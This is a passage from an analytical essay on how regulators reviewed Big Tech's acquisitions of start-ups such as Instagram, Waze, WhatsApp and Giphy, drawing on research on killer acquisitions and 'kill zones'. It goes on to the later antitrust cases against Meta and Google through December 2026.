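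The FTC's forecast can't be checked against what happened, because the agency gave no reasons when it closed its investigation of Facebook's Instagram acquisition on 22 August 2012. Its letters said that no further action was "warranted by the Commission at this time" (King & Wood Mallesons, *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead*, 2012).

Defenders of the clearance can reasonably reply that Instagram did well *because* Facebook bought it. Facebook supplied computing infrastructure, experience of running a very large social network and a working advertising business. Snapchat supports this view. It stayed independent and won a large audience, but struggled to turn attention into revenue. Argentesi and colleagues accept much of this argument. They doubt that the same gains would have come about if no social network had bought Instagram, and they think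 that users and advertisers both benefited.

Snapchat's success also suggests that the merger did not close the market to competitors. By 2018, Britons spent 18% of their social networking time on Snapchat, and Facebook's own share had fallen from 86% in 2015 to 58%.

But the defence explains Instagram's growth, not what happened to competition. In Britain, Facebook and Instagram each earned far more advertising revenue than rival services for each hour people spent on them. That may reflect better advertising technology, the power to charge more, or both. The share of British Facebook users who also visited Instagram rose from 29% in 2015 to almost 60% in 2018, and an advertiser who wanted to reach them on either service had to buy from the same company. Instagram was also hardly failing before Facebook owned it, since it had already reached 24 million users.

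Lear's team declines to say what Instagram would have become if it had stayed independent, but argues that the authorities might have done better to risk blocking a harmless deal, because real challengers to Facebook were so rare. That judgement is reasonable, but the team made it in 2019, knowing how large Instagram had become.

### Google and Waze

Waze was an Israeli company whose app gave drivers spoken directions and warned them about traffic. Much of its information came from users, because the app tracked how fast they were moving and let them report accidents and correct the map. Google, which already had the leading map app, bought Waze on 11 June 2013 for $966 million. The UK's Office of Fair Trading (OFT) opened its investigation in September, after the deal had closed. In the United States, the FTC had also contacted Google, according to Mobile World Live's *Google/Waze deal in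 UK OFT spotlight*, but it never challenged the purchase.

Google and Waze first argued that the OFT had no power to review the deal because their apps were free, so they were not engaged in economic activity. The OFT rejected this argument in *Completed acquisition by Motorola Mobility Holding (Google, Inc.) of Waze Mobile Limited* (2013), because it would exempt any company that was still investing and had not yet earned anything. It then applied the share of supply test and found that the two companies together had more than a quarter of navigation app downloads.

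On the merits, the OFT asked the right general question. It compared the merger with a future in which Waze stayed independent, and asked whether Google was removing a company that might become a disruptive rival. Plenty of evidence suggested that it was. Waze's British user numbers had risen quickly since 2010, and worldwide it was growing faster than comparable apps. In September 2012, Apple had recommended Waze to iPhone owners while fixing its own faulty map app. Several competitors told the OFT that Waze might be uniquely placed to challenge Google, and that a newcomer would struggle to build a similar community of drivers.

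The OFT cleared the deal because it thought Waze was too small in Britain to have a good map and was not persuaded that the company had reached the scale at which "significant and insuperable network effects" would speed up its growth. It also expected Apple Maps to keep Google in check.

Argentesi and colleagues find fault with both. An app needs a feedback loop to grow quickly, not insuperable network effects. Waze had such a loop, because more drivers produced better maps and traffic reports, which attracted more drivers. No nascent competitor could have passed the OFT's test, since by the time Waze's network effects were insuperable, it would have been the incumbent.

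Apple Maps ran only on Apple's devices, which made up about 30% of British smartphone sales. If Google let its map app get worse on Android, perhaps by filling it with advertisements, Android owners could not switch to Apple Maps without buying another phone. The OFT conceded in a footnote that most users could not switch directly, but replied that competition to sell handsets would spread any improvement from one system to the other. That could be true only if Google could not treat Android owners worse than iPhone owners, which the OFT did not check.

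The OFT also did not examine how Google's purchase of Waze would affect advertisers or other buyers of location data, although some competitors had described Waze's data as scarce. It looked only at whether the deal would harm drivers, from whom Google earned almost nothing.

Officials could have seen in 2013 that the reasoning was weak in places, but the outcome is much less clear. In January 2015, 66% of British navigation app users used Google Maps, 30% used Apple Maps and 2% used Waze. The OFT could claim that this showed it was right about Waze, but a critic could answer that Google owned Waze by then and had little reason to make it compete with Google Maps. Few other apps used information from drivers, and those that did attracted hardly any users, which fits the competitors' warning. But Google and Waze did improve their apps by combining their strengths. Lear's team concluded that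 the evidence could not show whether consumers had gained or lost.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook bought WhatsApp for $19 billion, about 19 times what it had paid for Instagram. WhatsApp sold no advertising and had 600 million users, so the price was roughly $32 per user. Facebook notified the European Commission of the deal on 29 August 2014, and the Commission approved it without conditions on 3 October, at the end of its short first-phase review (*The European Commission unconditionally clears the Facebook/WhatsApp merger*, 2015).

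In its review of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, the European Commission examined messaging, social networking and advertising. It accepted that network effects might help a large messaging network shut out competitors, but it thought these effects were weaker here because people kept several messaging apps on one phone, the market was young and its leaders changed often, and launching an app took little time or money. *Commission approves acquisition of WhatsApp by Facebook* (2014) names Line, Viber, iMessage, Telegram, WeChat and Google Hangouts as alternatives. It also treats WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger as distant competitors, because WhatsApp identified people by phone number and Messenger by Facebook profile, and many people used both.

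The argument about entry is the weak one. A new messaging app is easy to launch, but it threatens a firm with 600 million users only if people can persuade their friends to move to it, which is very hard. Multi-homing (using several apps at once) was also less reassuring here than in the Skype case, because many people were using both WhatsApp and Messenger, and the merger put the two under one owner.

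The Commission reasoned in a similar way about social networking. Some companies told it that WhatsApp was already a social network that competed with Facebook. It replied that Facebook offered a much richer service, and that joining the two would add few new members because their users already overlapped. Telefónica's *Facebook/Whatsapp* objected that conversations were moving from social networks to messaging apps, and that the Commission should have opened an in-depth second phase to study this. Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms company, had a stake in the matter because free messaging was reducing its income from texts, but it described accurately how people's habits were changing.

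The Commission came closest to predicting what happened when it looked at advertising. It considered whether Facebook might put advertisements into WhatsApp, or use WhatsApp's data to target advertisements on Facebook. Neither possibility concerned it, because enough other companies sold targeted advertising and a great deal of valuable data about internet users was outside Facebook's exclusive control. A telecoms lobby group had warned about the combined data, according to AFP's *EU clears Facebook's $19 bn buyout of WhatsApp* (2014). The Commission treated data only as an advantage in selling advertisements, and said that privacy concerns were outside competition law.

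The Commission's reasoning left out the possibility that messaging apps compete on privacy. WhatsApp carried no advertising and stored no messages on its servers, which set it apart from Facebook. A buyer that made it less private would lower the quality of a free product, much as a monopolist might raise the price of a paid one. The Commission could have considered this as part of an ordinary competition analysis without becoming a privacy regulator.

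During the review, Facebook twice told the Commission that it could not reliably match Facebook accounts to WhatsApp accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp changed its terms so that its users' phone numbers could be linked to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017), well under 1% of the price of WhatsApp. Facebook admitted breaking the rules but said the errors were not intentional.

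The clearance stood despite Facebook's false statement, because in 2014 the Commission had also assessed the merger on the assumption that Facebook could match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts, and had reached the same conclusion. Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* explains that Facebook's claim was an extra reason for clearance. The consumer organisation BEUC was disappointed that the Commission did not revise its decision (*Facebook/WhatsApp merger*).

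The Commission's position is consistent, but it makes the error harder to excuse. By its own account, the fact Facebook deceived officials about did not matter, so the clearance rests entirely on its judgement that other companies had enough data and advertising space to compete with Facebook. That judgement has held up in one respect, because Google and others continued to sell targeted advertising and WhatsApp carried no advertisements until 2025. But in mobile display, where Facebook's advertising business was strongest, its American share was already 37% in the year of the clearance.

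### The pattern in the four files

People remember these four deals because the buyers paid large sums and most of the apps went on to flourish. Authorities also cleared hundreds of purchases that are now forgotten, so these cases can show how the reasoning went wrong but not how often it did.

Reviewers often had trouble with measurement. The OFT judged photo apps by downloads, which are a poor measure of how much people use them. Argentesi and colleagues found a related problem in a 2013 case, when the travel agency group Priceline bought Kayak, a site that compares travel prices. The OFT was reassured by Kayak's small share of revenue. But travel agencies charge hotels much larger commissions than comparison sites do, so Kayak could have a small share of revenue and still matter a good deal to people looking for a hotel. The OFT never assessed a related deal, Expedia's purchase of Trivago,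 which met neither of the UK's tests for review.

British reviewers also normally look only about two years ahead when they judge whether new competitors will arrive. Instagram did not start selling advertisements in Britain until nearly three years after its acquisition was cleared. iAd's weakness, by contrast, was visible within two years, but by then Google owned AdMob.

Purchase prices could have served as a warning. A buyer pays between what the target is worth on its own and the most the buyer would be willing to pay, so a very high price for a company with little revenue means that the buyer expects a large gain from the deal. Argentesi and colleagues suggest that reviewers should use price to decide which deals need a closer look. Price alone cannot show whether a deal is harmful, because the gain may come from making a better product as easily as from removing a rival.

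The reviewers' most consistent error was to demand solid evidence that a young company would become a serious competitor while accepting much thinner evidence that someone else would. The OFT gave little weight to a deal Waze was seeking to have its app pre-installed on phones, since the deal might not have gone through. Yet in the same decision it supposed that another company might develop its own version of Waze's method. The FTC relied on competition from an advertising network that had not opened. The OFT thought that other apps could copy Instagram's growth, and the Commission relied on the fact that anyone could launch a messaging app.

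The law explains some of this, because doubts about the target's future make it harder to prove that harm is likely. But the law does not require reviewers to be optimistic about future rivals. The OFT's guidelines required new competition to be "timely, likely and sufficient" before it could count in a merger's favour. In the Waze case, the OFT quoted this standard and then decided that it did not need to reach a firm conclusion on whether the standard was met.

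Lear's team is fairly forgiving about the rest. They consider the British decisions legitimate and say that people understand digital markets better now than in 2012. That is fair for the economics of advertising, much of which was developed later. It is less convincing for predictions about rivals, because Stutz and Brunell had already pointed out in June 2010 that other phone makers might have every incentive to build an advertising network and still fail to build a successful one.

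## Did buying start-ups reduce competition in general?

AdMob, Instagram, Waze and WhatsApp were four purchases among hundreds. The Digital Competition Expert Panel's *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), a review for the British government led by the American economist Jason Furman, counted more than 400 by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft over a decade. No authority had blocked any of them. Close to 250 came in the last five years of the decade, and the CMA investigated none of these. It considered calling in about 30 for review and decided each time that the deal needed no closer look.

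The panel reasoned that authorities could not have blocked any harmless purchases, since they had blocked none, and had probably let some harmful ones through. This does not prove that they were too lenient, since every deal could have been harmless. But that would be surprising for more than 400 deals, mostly for young companies whose futures were uncertain. The panel thought that the large majority of the purchases had probably done no harm or had helped consumers, and it did not re-examine individual decisions.

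American reviewers never saw most of these deals. The FTC ordered the same five companies to list the acquisitions they had made between 2010 and 2019 without notifying the government, and its *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) counts 819. In 101 of them, a platform had hired at least a quarter of the non-sales staff of another firm, or of one of its units, within a year. Another 91 were patent purchases. After the FTC excluded both groups and deals below $1 million, 616 remained, about two-thirds of them worth less than $25 million. The total is higher than the Furman panel's partly because it includes minority stakes and purchases of part of a firm.

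Many of the deals were too small to report, but 94 of the 616 were above the price at which notification can become compulsory. These did not have to be reported either because an exemption applied or because the deal was in the middle price range, where the firms' size also counts, and a firm had too little in sales or assets. Another nine deals would have passed the same price if the FTC had counted the extra pay that buyers promised to founders and key staff. More than three-quarters of the deals also barred founders and key staff from competing with the buyer for a time.

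The FTC drew no conclusion about harm. Argentesi and colleagues sorted 299 publicly disclosed purchases by what the target did. Google made 168 of them, Facebook 71 and Amazon 60. The targets included 51 companies that made or sold physical goods, 50 that made communication apps, 43 in AI and data analysis, and 40 that made tools for software developers. Most of the targets' products complemented the buyer's own, and direct competitors seemed to be a minority.

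That is only partly reassuring, because the classification reflects what a company did when the platform bought it. The median age of Facebook's targets was two and a half years (four for Google's and six and a half for Amazon's), and a two-year-old company can still move into a different business. A complementary purchase can also hurt competition if it keeps a useful product from the buyer's rivals. The classification alone cannot show how often either happened.

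### Buying a product to end it

A company that buys a competing product may not want to finish developing it. Suppose a drug company earns $100 million from a medicine, and a small firm is working on an alternative that would cost $20 million to finish. If the small firm stayed independent, it would finish the drug because it would earn $40 million from it, and the established company's profit would fall to $50 million. If the established company owned both drugs, it would earn $110 million, since the new one would mostly take sales from the old one. It would shelve the new drug rather than spend $20 million to earn an extra $10 million. It could afford to pay the small firm well, because buying the drug protects $50 million of profit.

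Economists call such a deal a killer acquisition. The best evidence that they happen comes from *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021), which followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across about 25 years. Drug projects are easy to follow because they pass through recorded stages even when they change owners. A purchase counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that targeted the same kind of condition and worked in the same way. After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than the other purchased projects. Before the purchase, the two groups did not differ.

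The effect was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and where its own patent still had a long time to run, since it had the most to lose in those cases. Purchases of overlapping projects, unlike other purchases, also bunched just below the price at which firms had to notify the FTC. Cunningham and colleagues checked several innocent explanations. Buyers might have dropped the weaker of several projects, but the result held for targets with only one drug. Buyers might have wanted the scientists instead of the drug, but only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there.

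"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the purchases it studied were killer acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year. So even in the industry with the best evidence, more than nine in ten purchases were not killer acquisitions. The estimate is indirect, because nobody observed the buyers' motives.

The study is doubtful evidence about software. Truth on the Market's *The Furman Report is a Flimsy Basis for a New UK Competition* (2020), a critical commentary on the British review, objects that the panel supported its concern about killer acquisitions with this one study, which covers only medicines. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that technology is different. Patents protect software less well, so buying one app does not stop somebody else from writing a similar one. Staff matter more, so an app may disappear because its makers have moved to a better product at the new owner.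 Outsiders also have much less data on what happened to each project.

The valuable part of a social network is its users, and a buyer that shut the network down would lose them. Facebook removed Instagram as a possible competitor while helping it to grow, so a count of discontinued products would not include that kind of harm.

Facebook's purchase of Giphy in 2020 comes closer to the pattern in medicines. Giphy supplied GIFs, short looping videos that people add to their messages, and handled 60 to 70% of GIF searches made through other apps. According to *The Facebook-Giphy merger* (Spiegel, 2025), Giphy had begun to charge American brands for placing their GIFs at the top of the results. This advertising service earned an estimated $27.5 million a year, and Giphy planned to take it abroad. Facebook ended the service as part of the merger and did not take on the sales team.

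Facebook said it bought Giphy because it feared that Giphy would close and leave Instagram without GIFs, but Spiegel points out that there was no evidence that Giphy was in financial distress. The CMA ordered Facebook to sell Giphy, the first time any authority had blocked a purchase by one of the giants. It thought that Giphy could have become a competitor for display advertising, and that Facebook might deny GIFs to rival social networks. Spiegel considers the advertising argument much more controversial than the other concern, because it depends on uncertain predictions.

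Facebook bought Giphy for $315 million and sold it in 2023 for about $53 million. The loss could mean that Giphy was worth far more to Facebook than to anybody else, but Giphy had no advertising business by then, so the prices are hard to compare. Spiegel also cites a finding that Giphy paid dividends before Facebook bought it, which brought its assets below the American threshold for merger notification.

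### Do investors avoid the platforms' markets?

Buying start-ups might also discourage people from founding new ones. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in exchange for shares, sometimes speak of a "kill zone" around the largest platforms. Lexxion's *Venture capital and antitrust* quotes a partner at one firm who will not invest in anything too close to Facebook, Google or Amazon, and a director at another who does not think investors worry about these companies.

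Buying start-ups could discourage investment in new ones, even though a high price for one start-up ought to encourage others. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) explains how this could happen. Suppose a new service is better than the incumbent's, and some enthusiasts are thinking of switching, which takes effort. If they expect the incumbent to buy the service soon and build its best features into its own, they will wait. Ordinary users then see fewer people on the new service and stay away too. With few users, the start-up is worth little on its own and has to accept a low price. Investors who foresee this do not fund it. This can happen without the incumbent doing anything underhand, as long as everyone expects regulators to allow the purchase.

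In a revision published in 2021, Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan tested this on the nine software companies that Google (seven) and Facebook (two) bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. They used company descriptions to find start-ups similar to each target, then measured those start-ups' share of all venture investment in software. In the three years after a purchase, that share fell by more than 40% and the relative number of deals fell by more than 20%. The result also held for start-ups that were similar to the target but not close substitutes for it, which makes it less likely that investors were just abandoning companies that had hoped to be bought in the target's place.

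Nine purchases is a very small sample, though. The relative number of deals was already declining before the purchases, and a platform may well buy into a field just after investors' enthusiasm has peaked. The comparison with other software takeovers is also unstable. In the 2020 version, funding for similar start-ups rose by more than 40% after other companies' purchases, but in the 2021 regressions it fell, by about a third as much as it did after Google's and Facebook's. The three economists wrote that it would be premature to base antitrust policy on their evidence.

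Other researchers have used larger samples. *Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups* (Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, 2026) examined purchases by the five companies and IBM, using differences in when those purchases reached each product market. *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, by Bauer and Prado, used a sample of 392 purchases and 32,367 venture deals, according to *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023), a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF. *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2025) compared the fields of American ventures that were sold with the fields of similar ventures that stayed independent.

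| Study | Purchases examined | Venture funding in the same field afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kamepalli and colleagues | Nine by Google and Facebook, 2006–2018 | Fell by over 40% in three years |
| Koski and colleagues | By six technology giants, in more than 740 markets, 2003–2021 | Fell, and fewer new companies entered |
| Bauer and Prado | 392 by the technology giants, 2010–2020 | Rose in the short run |
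| Jin and colleagues | US technology ventures sold in 2014–2016 | Rose, especially where there were few ventures |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues studied technology ventures in general, and most buyers of start-ups are not dominant platforms. Their finding fits the ordinary expectation that investors take a sale as a sign that a field is worth entering. Bauer and Prado studied the giants, but across whole segments of industry, where a general rise could hide a drop in funding for the closest competitors. The increase they found faded within months, while the fall in *Kill Zone* developed over three years. Both could be true if a purchase first draws investors' attention to a field and later puts them off.

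Bauer and Prado's disagreement with Koski and colleagues is harder to explain away, because both studies cover many purchases by the giants. Koski and colleagues' study is better designed to answer the question about competition, because it measured the entry of new companies as well as funding, and over a longer period. But no method fully solves the problem that the giants choose where to buy. If they buy into maturing fields, entry would have slowed anyway.

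Overall funding trends are a poor test for a kill zone, because total funding can grow while investors avoid the few areas closest to the platforms, where new competitors would matter most. *Analysis of the Performance of European Venture Capital Funded Startups* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, relies on these trends to conclude that Europe had no kill zone, since venture funding generally grew until 2021.

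### The prospect of a sale

Companies that oppose stricter merger rules often say that many start-ups would never get funded without the chance of a sale. Uber told the Furman panel that a possible purchase by a larger incumbent was an important part of investors' expected returns. Uber had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic is sound. Suppose an investor is asked for $5 million. A 10% chance of selling the company for $60 million is worth $6 million on average, and a 1% chance that it will grow into an independent business worth $300 million is worth another $3 million. The investment is worth making at a total of $9 million, but if nobody were allowed to buy the company, it would be worth only $3 million and the investor would refuse.

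But if the law stopped only the dominant platform from buying, and the next-best buyer would pay $40 million, the expected return would be $7 million and the start-up would still get funded. Its chance of succeeding alone might also improve if users no longer expected the dominant platform to absorb it.

The best available estimates of these effects, which Spiegel reports, come from the economist Eisfeld in 2024. Eisfeld predicts that banning all purchases of software start-ups would reduce the entry of new companies by 8 to 20% in markets where profits are low, but that blocking only purchases by large strategic buyers would increase entry by more than 4% in the affected markets. No government has tried either policy, but the predictions suggest that the funding argument is much stronger against a general ban than against a rule for a few buyers.

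The prospect of a sale also affects what people build. Petropoulos, Parker and Van Alstyne, who studied two decades of purchases by the giants, say that founders often start companies in order to sell them to a platform. They find that most platform purchases involve small firms and pose little risk to competition, and they recommend tougher treatment only for purchases of direct or potential substitutes. Yet a founder who hopes to sell to Google has good reason to make something that improves Google's products. Cunningham and colleagues note that in the drug industry, the hope of being bought could encourage close copies of existing medicines instead of new ones. Venture funding could therefore rise while fewer companies try to replace the incumbent.

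### Rivals that never emerged

Most of these studies use commercial databases of start-ups, such as Crunchbase and PitchBook, which leave out people who gave up the idea of competing with Facebook before starting a company. Researchers can estimate that fewer companies entered a market than expected, as Koski and colleagues do, but they cannot tell whether any of the missing companies would have become important.

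An average is also a poor way to detect a rare but large loss. If one in a hundred of the FTC's 616 deals, or about six, had removed a serious future rival, the average across all 616 would hardly change, even if those six harmed competition more than the others helped it. The finding that most purchases were harmless is therefore consistent with a few having done great harm, and the evidence for it is little help in judging the purchase of Instagram.

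The platforms also did not choose their targets at random. Petropoulos and colleagues describe how Facebook used Onavo, an Israeli analytics company, to learn which apps people had downloaded and how often they used them. A British parliamentary inquiry found that this helped Facebook decide which companies to buy and which to treat as a threat. If a platform can spot a threatening start-up before anyone else, its most important purchases will mostly be the few companies that would have done best alone. Comparing these companies with ordinary start-ups that stayed independent would then understate what the public lost.

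The natural test would be to compare markets where authorities blocked a platform's purchase with similar markets where they allowed one. Kamepalli and colleagues wanted to do this but had no blocked purchase to study. Authorities have since blocked Facebook's purchase of Giphy, but Giphy had already lost its advertising business by the time Facebook sold it, so that case cannot show what Giphy would have become if Facebook had never bought it.

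## Could the mistakes be corrected later?

American agencies could still sue over conduct and mergers they had earlier allowed, because closing an inquiry or clearing a merger does not bar a later suit. They did so in three large monopolization cases. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Justice Department and groups of states sued Google over search in 2020 and over advertising technology in 2023. Meta won and Google lost both of its cases, but as of 5 December 2026 no judge had ordered Google to sell anything.

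The years in brackets count from the start of the conduct:

| Case | Conduct | Complaint | Ruling on monopoly | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 2012: purchase of Instagram | December 2020 (8) | November 2025, for Meta (13) | None |
| Google search | 2012 or earlier: contracts making Google the default on phones | October 2020 (8) | August 2024, against Google (12) | September 2025 (13) |
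| Google ad tech | About 2011: tying two advertising products together | January 2023 (12) | April 2025, against Google (14) | September 2026 (15) |

The starting dates for Google are approximate. The FTC's lawyers were already recommending a suit over the phone contracts in 2012. The ad tech date comes from the head of PubMatic, a competitor, who said the 2026 remedies would open the market for the first time in about 15 years. The dates of the ad tech complaint and the monopoly ruling come from the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment*.

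Officials let eight to twelve years pass before they filed, and the courts then took another two to five years to reach a verdict. The courts were slow, but most of the delay people often blame on them came before the cases were filed.

### The case against Meta

The FTC sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, so it had to prove that Meta held a monopoly in some market. It defined that market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a very small app called MeWe. The FTC argued that Meta had held a monopoly there since 2011 and had protected it by buying the companies most likely to threaten it.

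Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint in June 2021 because it claimed that Facebook's market share was above 60% without explaining how that share was measured, which is not obvious when the product is free. The agency rewrote the complaint with more data, and in January 2022 Boasberg let the case go ahead, warning that the FTC might "face a tall task" proving it. After a trial of more than six weeks in spring 2025, he ruled for Meta on 18 November.

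The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, and that proof that it had one in 2012 or 2020 was not enough. By 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spent most of the rest watching short videos by strangers, chosen by software, which TikTok and YouTube also offered. TikTok had arrived in the United States only in 2018, and Meta had copied it with a feature called Reels.

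To decide whether two apps belong in the same market, economists ask whether users would switch to the second if the first got slightly worse, for example by showing more advertisements. Boasberg had some unusually good evidence on this because several of the apps had been unavailable at times. Facebook and Instagram went down in 2021, India banned TikTok, and TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025. *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes Boasberg's conclusion that people who could not use Meta's apps turned first to TikTok and YouTube, and that people who lost TikTok or YouTube turned to Meta.

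This kind of evidence can mislead, because a monopolist will make its product worse or more expensive until its users are almost ready to leave. Users will then accept poor alternatives, which makes those alternatives look like close competitors. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the packaging material. The FTC raised this problem, but Boasberg was not persuaded. He had also found that Meta's apps were getting better. In one experiment, Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than those without it. In another, Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time there, so he concluded that ads made the app only slightly worse for users.

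That last result could mean that people do not mind advertisements, or that they put up with them because they have nowhere better to go. The FTC made a similar argument about surveys in which users said they were less satisfied but kept using the apps. Boasberg answered that users did have alternatives and were moving to them "in droves".

Market share decided the rest of the case, because American courts rarely find a monopoly below 70%. With TikTok and YouTube included in the market, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent. Boasberg thought it debatable whether YouTube belonged, so he also considered the market without it. There, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share of time at 54%, down from a comparable estimate of 58% for 2022. Meta's share of users was around 60%.

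That expert was Scott Hemphill, the legal scholar whose work on nascent competitors helped shape the debate about Instagram. Before the FTC sued, he urged it to investigate, proposed a theory of the case and suggested people to subpoena. Rancour, Schwartz and other lawyers at Skadden note in *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* that this history made Boasberg doubt whether Hemphill had an open mind.

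Boasberg never decided whether the purchases had harmed competition. He found that Meta had no monopoly in 2025, so he had no need to ask how it might have kept one, and he dropped WhatsApp from the analysis altogether. Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) therefore overstates the decision by reporting that he ruled the purchases did not violate antitrust law. The decision is no evidence that the reviewers of 2012 and 2014 were right.

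### Can competition in 2025 excuse a purchase in 2012?

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC seek an injunction when it has "reason to believe" that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg took the present tense literally. He acknowledged that it might be sensible to let the agency seek relief from the lingering effects of an old violation, but he thought Congress had not done so.

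The FTC gave notice of its appeal in January 2026. Its May brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), said that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision, and that such a requirement would leave courts unable to remedy past violations "that threaten to recur or continue to cause harm". The District of Columbia and 28 states supported the FTC, according to MLex's *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC* (2026).

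A hypothetical example shows the policy case for the FTC's position. Suppose a company buys its likeliest rival and earns an extra $5 billion a year as a result, until a new technology ends its advantage after nine years. If the FTC sues in the sixth year and the trial starts in the tenth, the company wins because its advantage is gone, and it keeps the $45 billion. It also has good reason to drag out the case. Boasberg's own account suggests how quickly a market can change, since his 2021 and 2022 opinions did not mention TikTok.

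Meta answers that an injunction is meant to protect future competition, and that breaking up the company would restore nothing if TikTok and YouTube already supply that competition. A court that looked back would also have to guess what Instagram would have become on its own, a question the reviewers in 2012 could not answer. Private parties can still sue over past harm for three times their losses, although they normally have only four years to do so. In its August 2026 brief, Meta called the FTC's reading of the statute unprecedented and contrary to recent Supreme Court decisions (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). It also stressed that friends' posts had fallen to less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026).

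The FTC seems to have the better argument about incentives. The argument about the statute's wording is closer, partly because "is violating" describes what the agency must believe when it sues, which could make the date of the complaint the natural date to use. But the FTC might still lose if the court used that date, December 2020. TikTok had been in the country for two years by then, and if it belonged in the market, Meta's share was probably still too low, given the estimate of 58% for 2022. So the FTC probably has to win on the facts too, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that observers expected a hard fight.

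The ruling also doesn't address the question most people care about, whether social media would be more competitive today if Instagram were independent. It could be, even if Meta has no monopoly, because Instagram's users are counted in the 30%. Section 7 of the Clayton Act comes closer to that question. Rancour and colleagues point out that agencies can usually presume harm in a merger between rivals whose combined share is 30%, much less than a monopoly case requires. The presumption would have been hard to apply to the Instagram deal, though, because an authority would first have had to show that a photo app was Facebook's rival.

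In October 2026 the FTC again asked the D.C. Circuit appeals court to reinstate its case against Meta, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The court had not ruled by 5 December.

### Google search and the sale of Chrome

Section 13(b) applies to the FTC, not the Justice Department, so the Google cases did not depend on this reading of the statute. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, chiefly through contracts that paid Apple, phone makers and others to make Google the default search engine. The department then asked him to ban the payments, force Google to sell its Chrome browser, and keep open the option of forcing a sale of Android later. He refused all three requests in September 2025.

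He did prohibit exclusivity. Under the terms reproduced in Picker's course materials, *Antitrust* (2025), Google may not pay for one product on condition that a partner places another, pay a partner on condition that a product stays in place for more than a year, or stop a partner from also distributing a rival search engine, browser or AI product. Google must also share some of its search index and data on how people use it with "qualified competitors", supply them with search results and text advertisements on commercial terms, and disclose important changes to its advertising auctions (Digiday's *Google won't have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial*).

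Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome mainly because he thought the government had "overreached", since Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. This reason had little to do with AI. Applying a standard from the Microsoft case, he also wanted stronger proof that the contracts, rather than the quality of Google's product, had caused its dominance. And he thought a sale would be risky and hard to carry out.

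Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mattered more to the rest of the ruling. The Justice Department had filed its complaint two years before ChatGPT came out, but by the 2025 hearing on remedies chatbots were a large part of the argument. Mehta thought that AI companies had the money and technology to compete with Google in a way that no search company had for decades. This made him more willing to let Google keep paying for defaults, since a strong rival might now outbid it. AI also made him generally cautious about predicting the market. But it widened the order too, because the restrictions cover Google's Gemini chatbot, which was not part of the original offence. The title of an interview with two specialists, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), is therefore only partly right about this case.

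Google and the enforcers both appealed the search monopoly ruling. The enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding and to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the finding reversed. It wrote in its brief, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)).

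The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), and there was no decision by 5 December. They still disagree about how to carry out the September 2025 order. Google has told Mehta that the government's proposals go beyond what he intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

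### Google's advertising technology

When a website has space to sell, software called a publisher ad server chooses the advertisement that fills it, often after an auction on an ad exchange. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, which it acquired with DoubleClick in 2008, and a leading exchange, AdX. On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two by requiring websites that wanted access to AdX's advertisers to use DFP.

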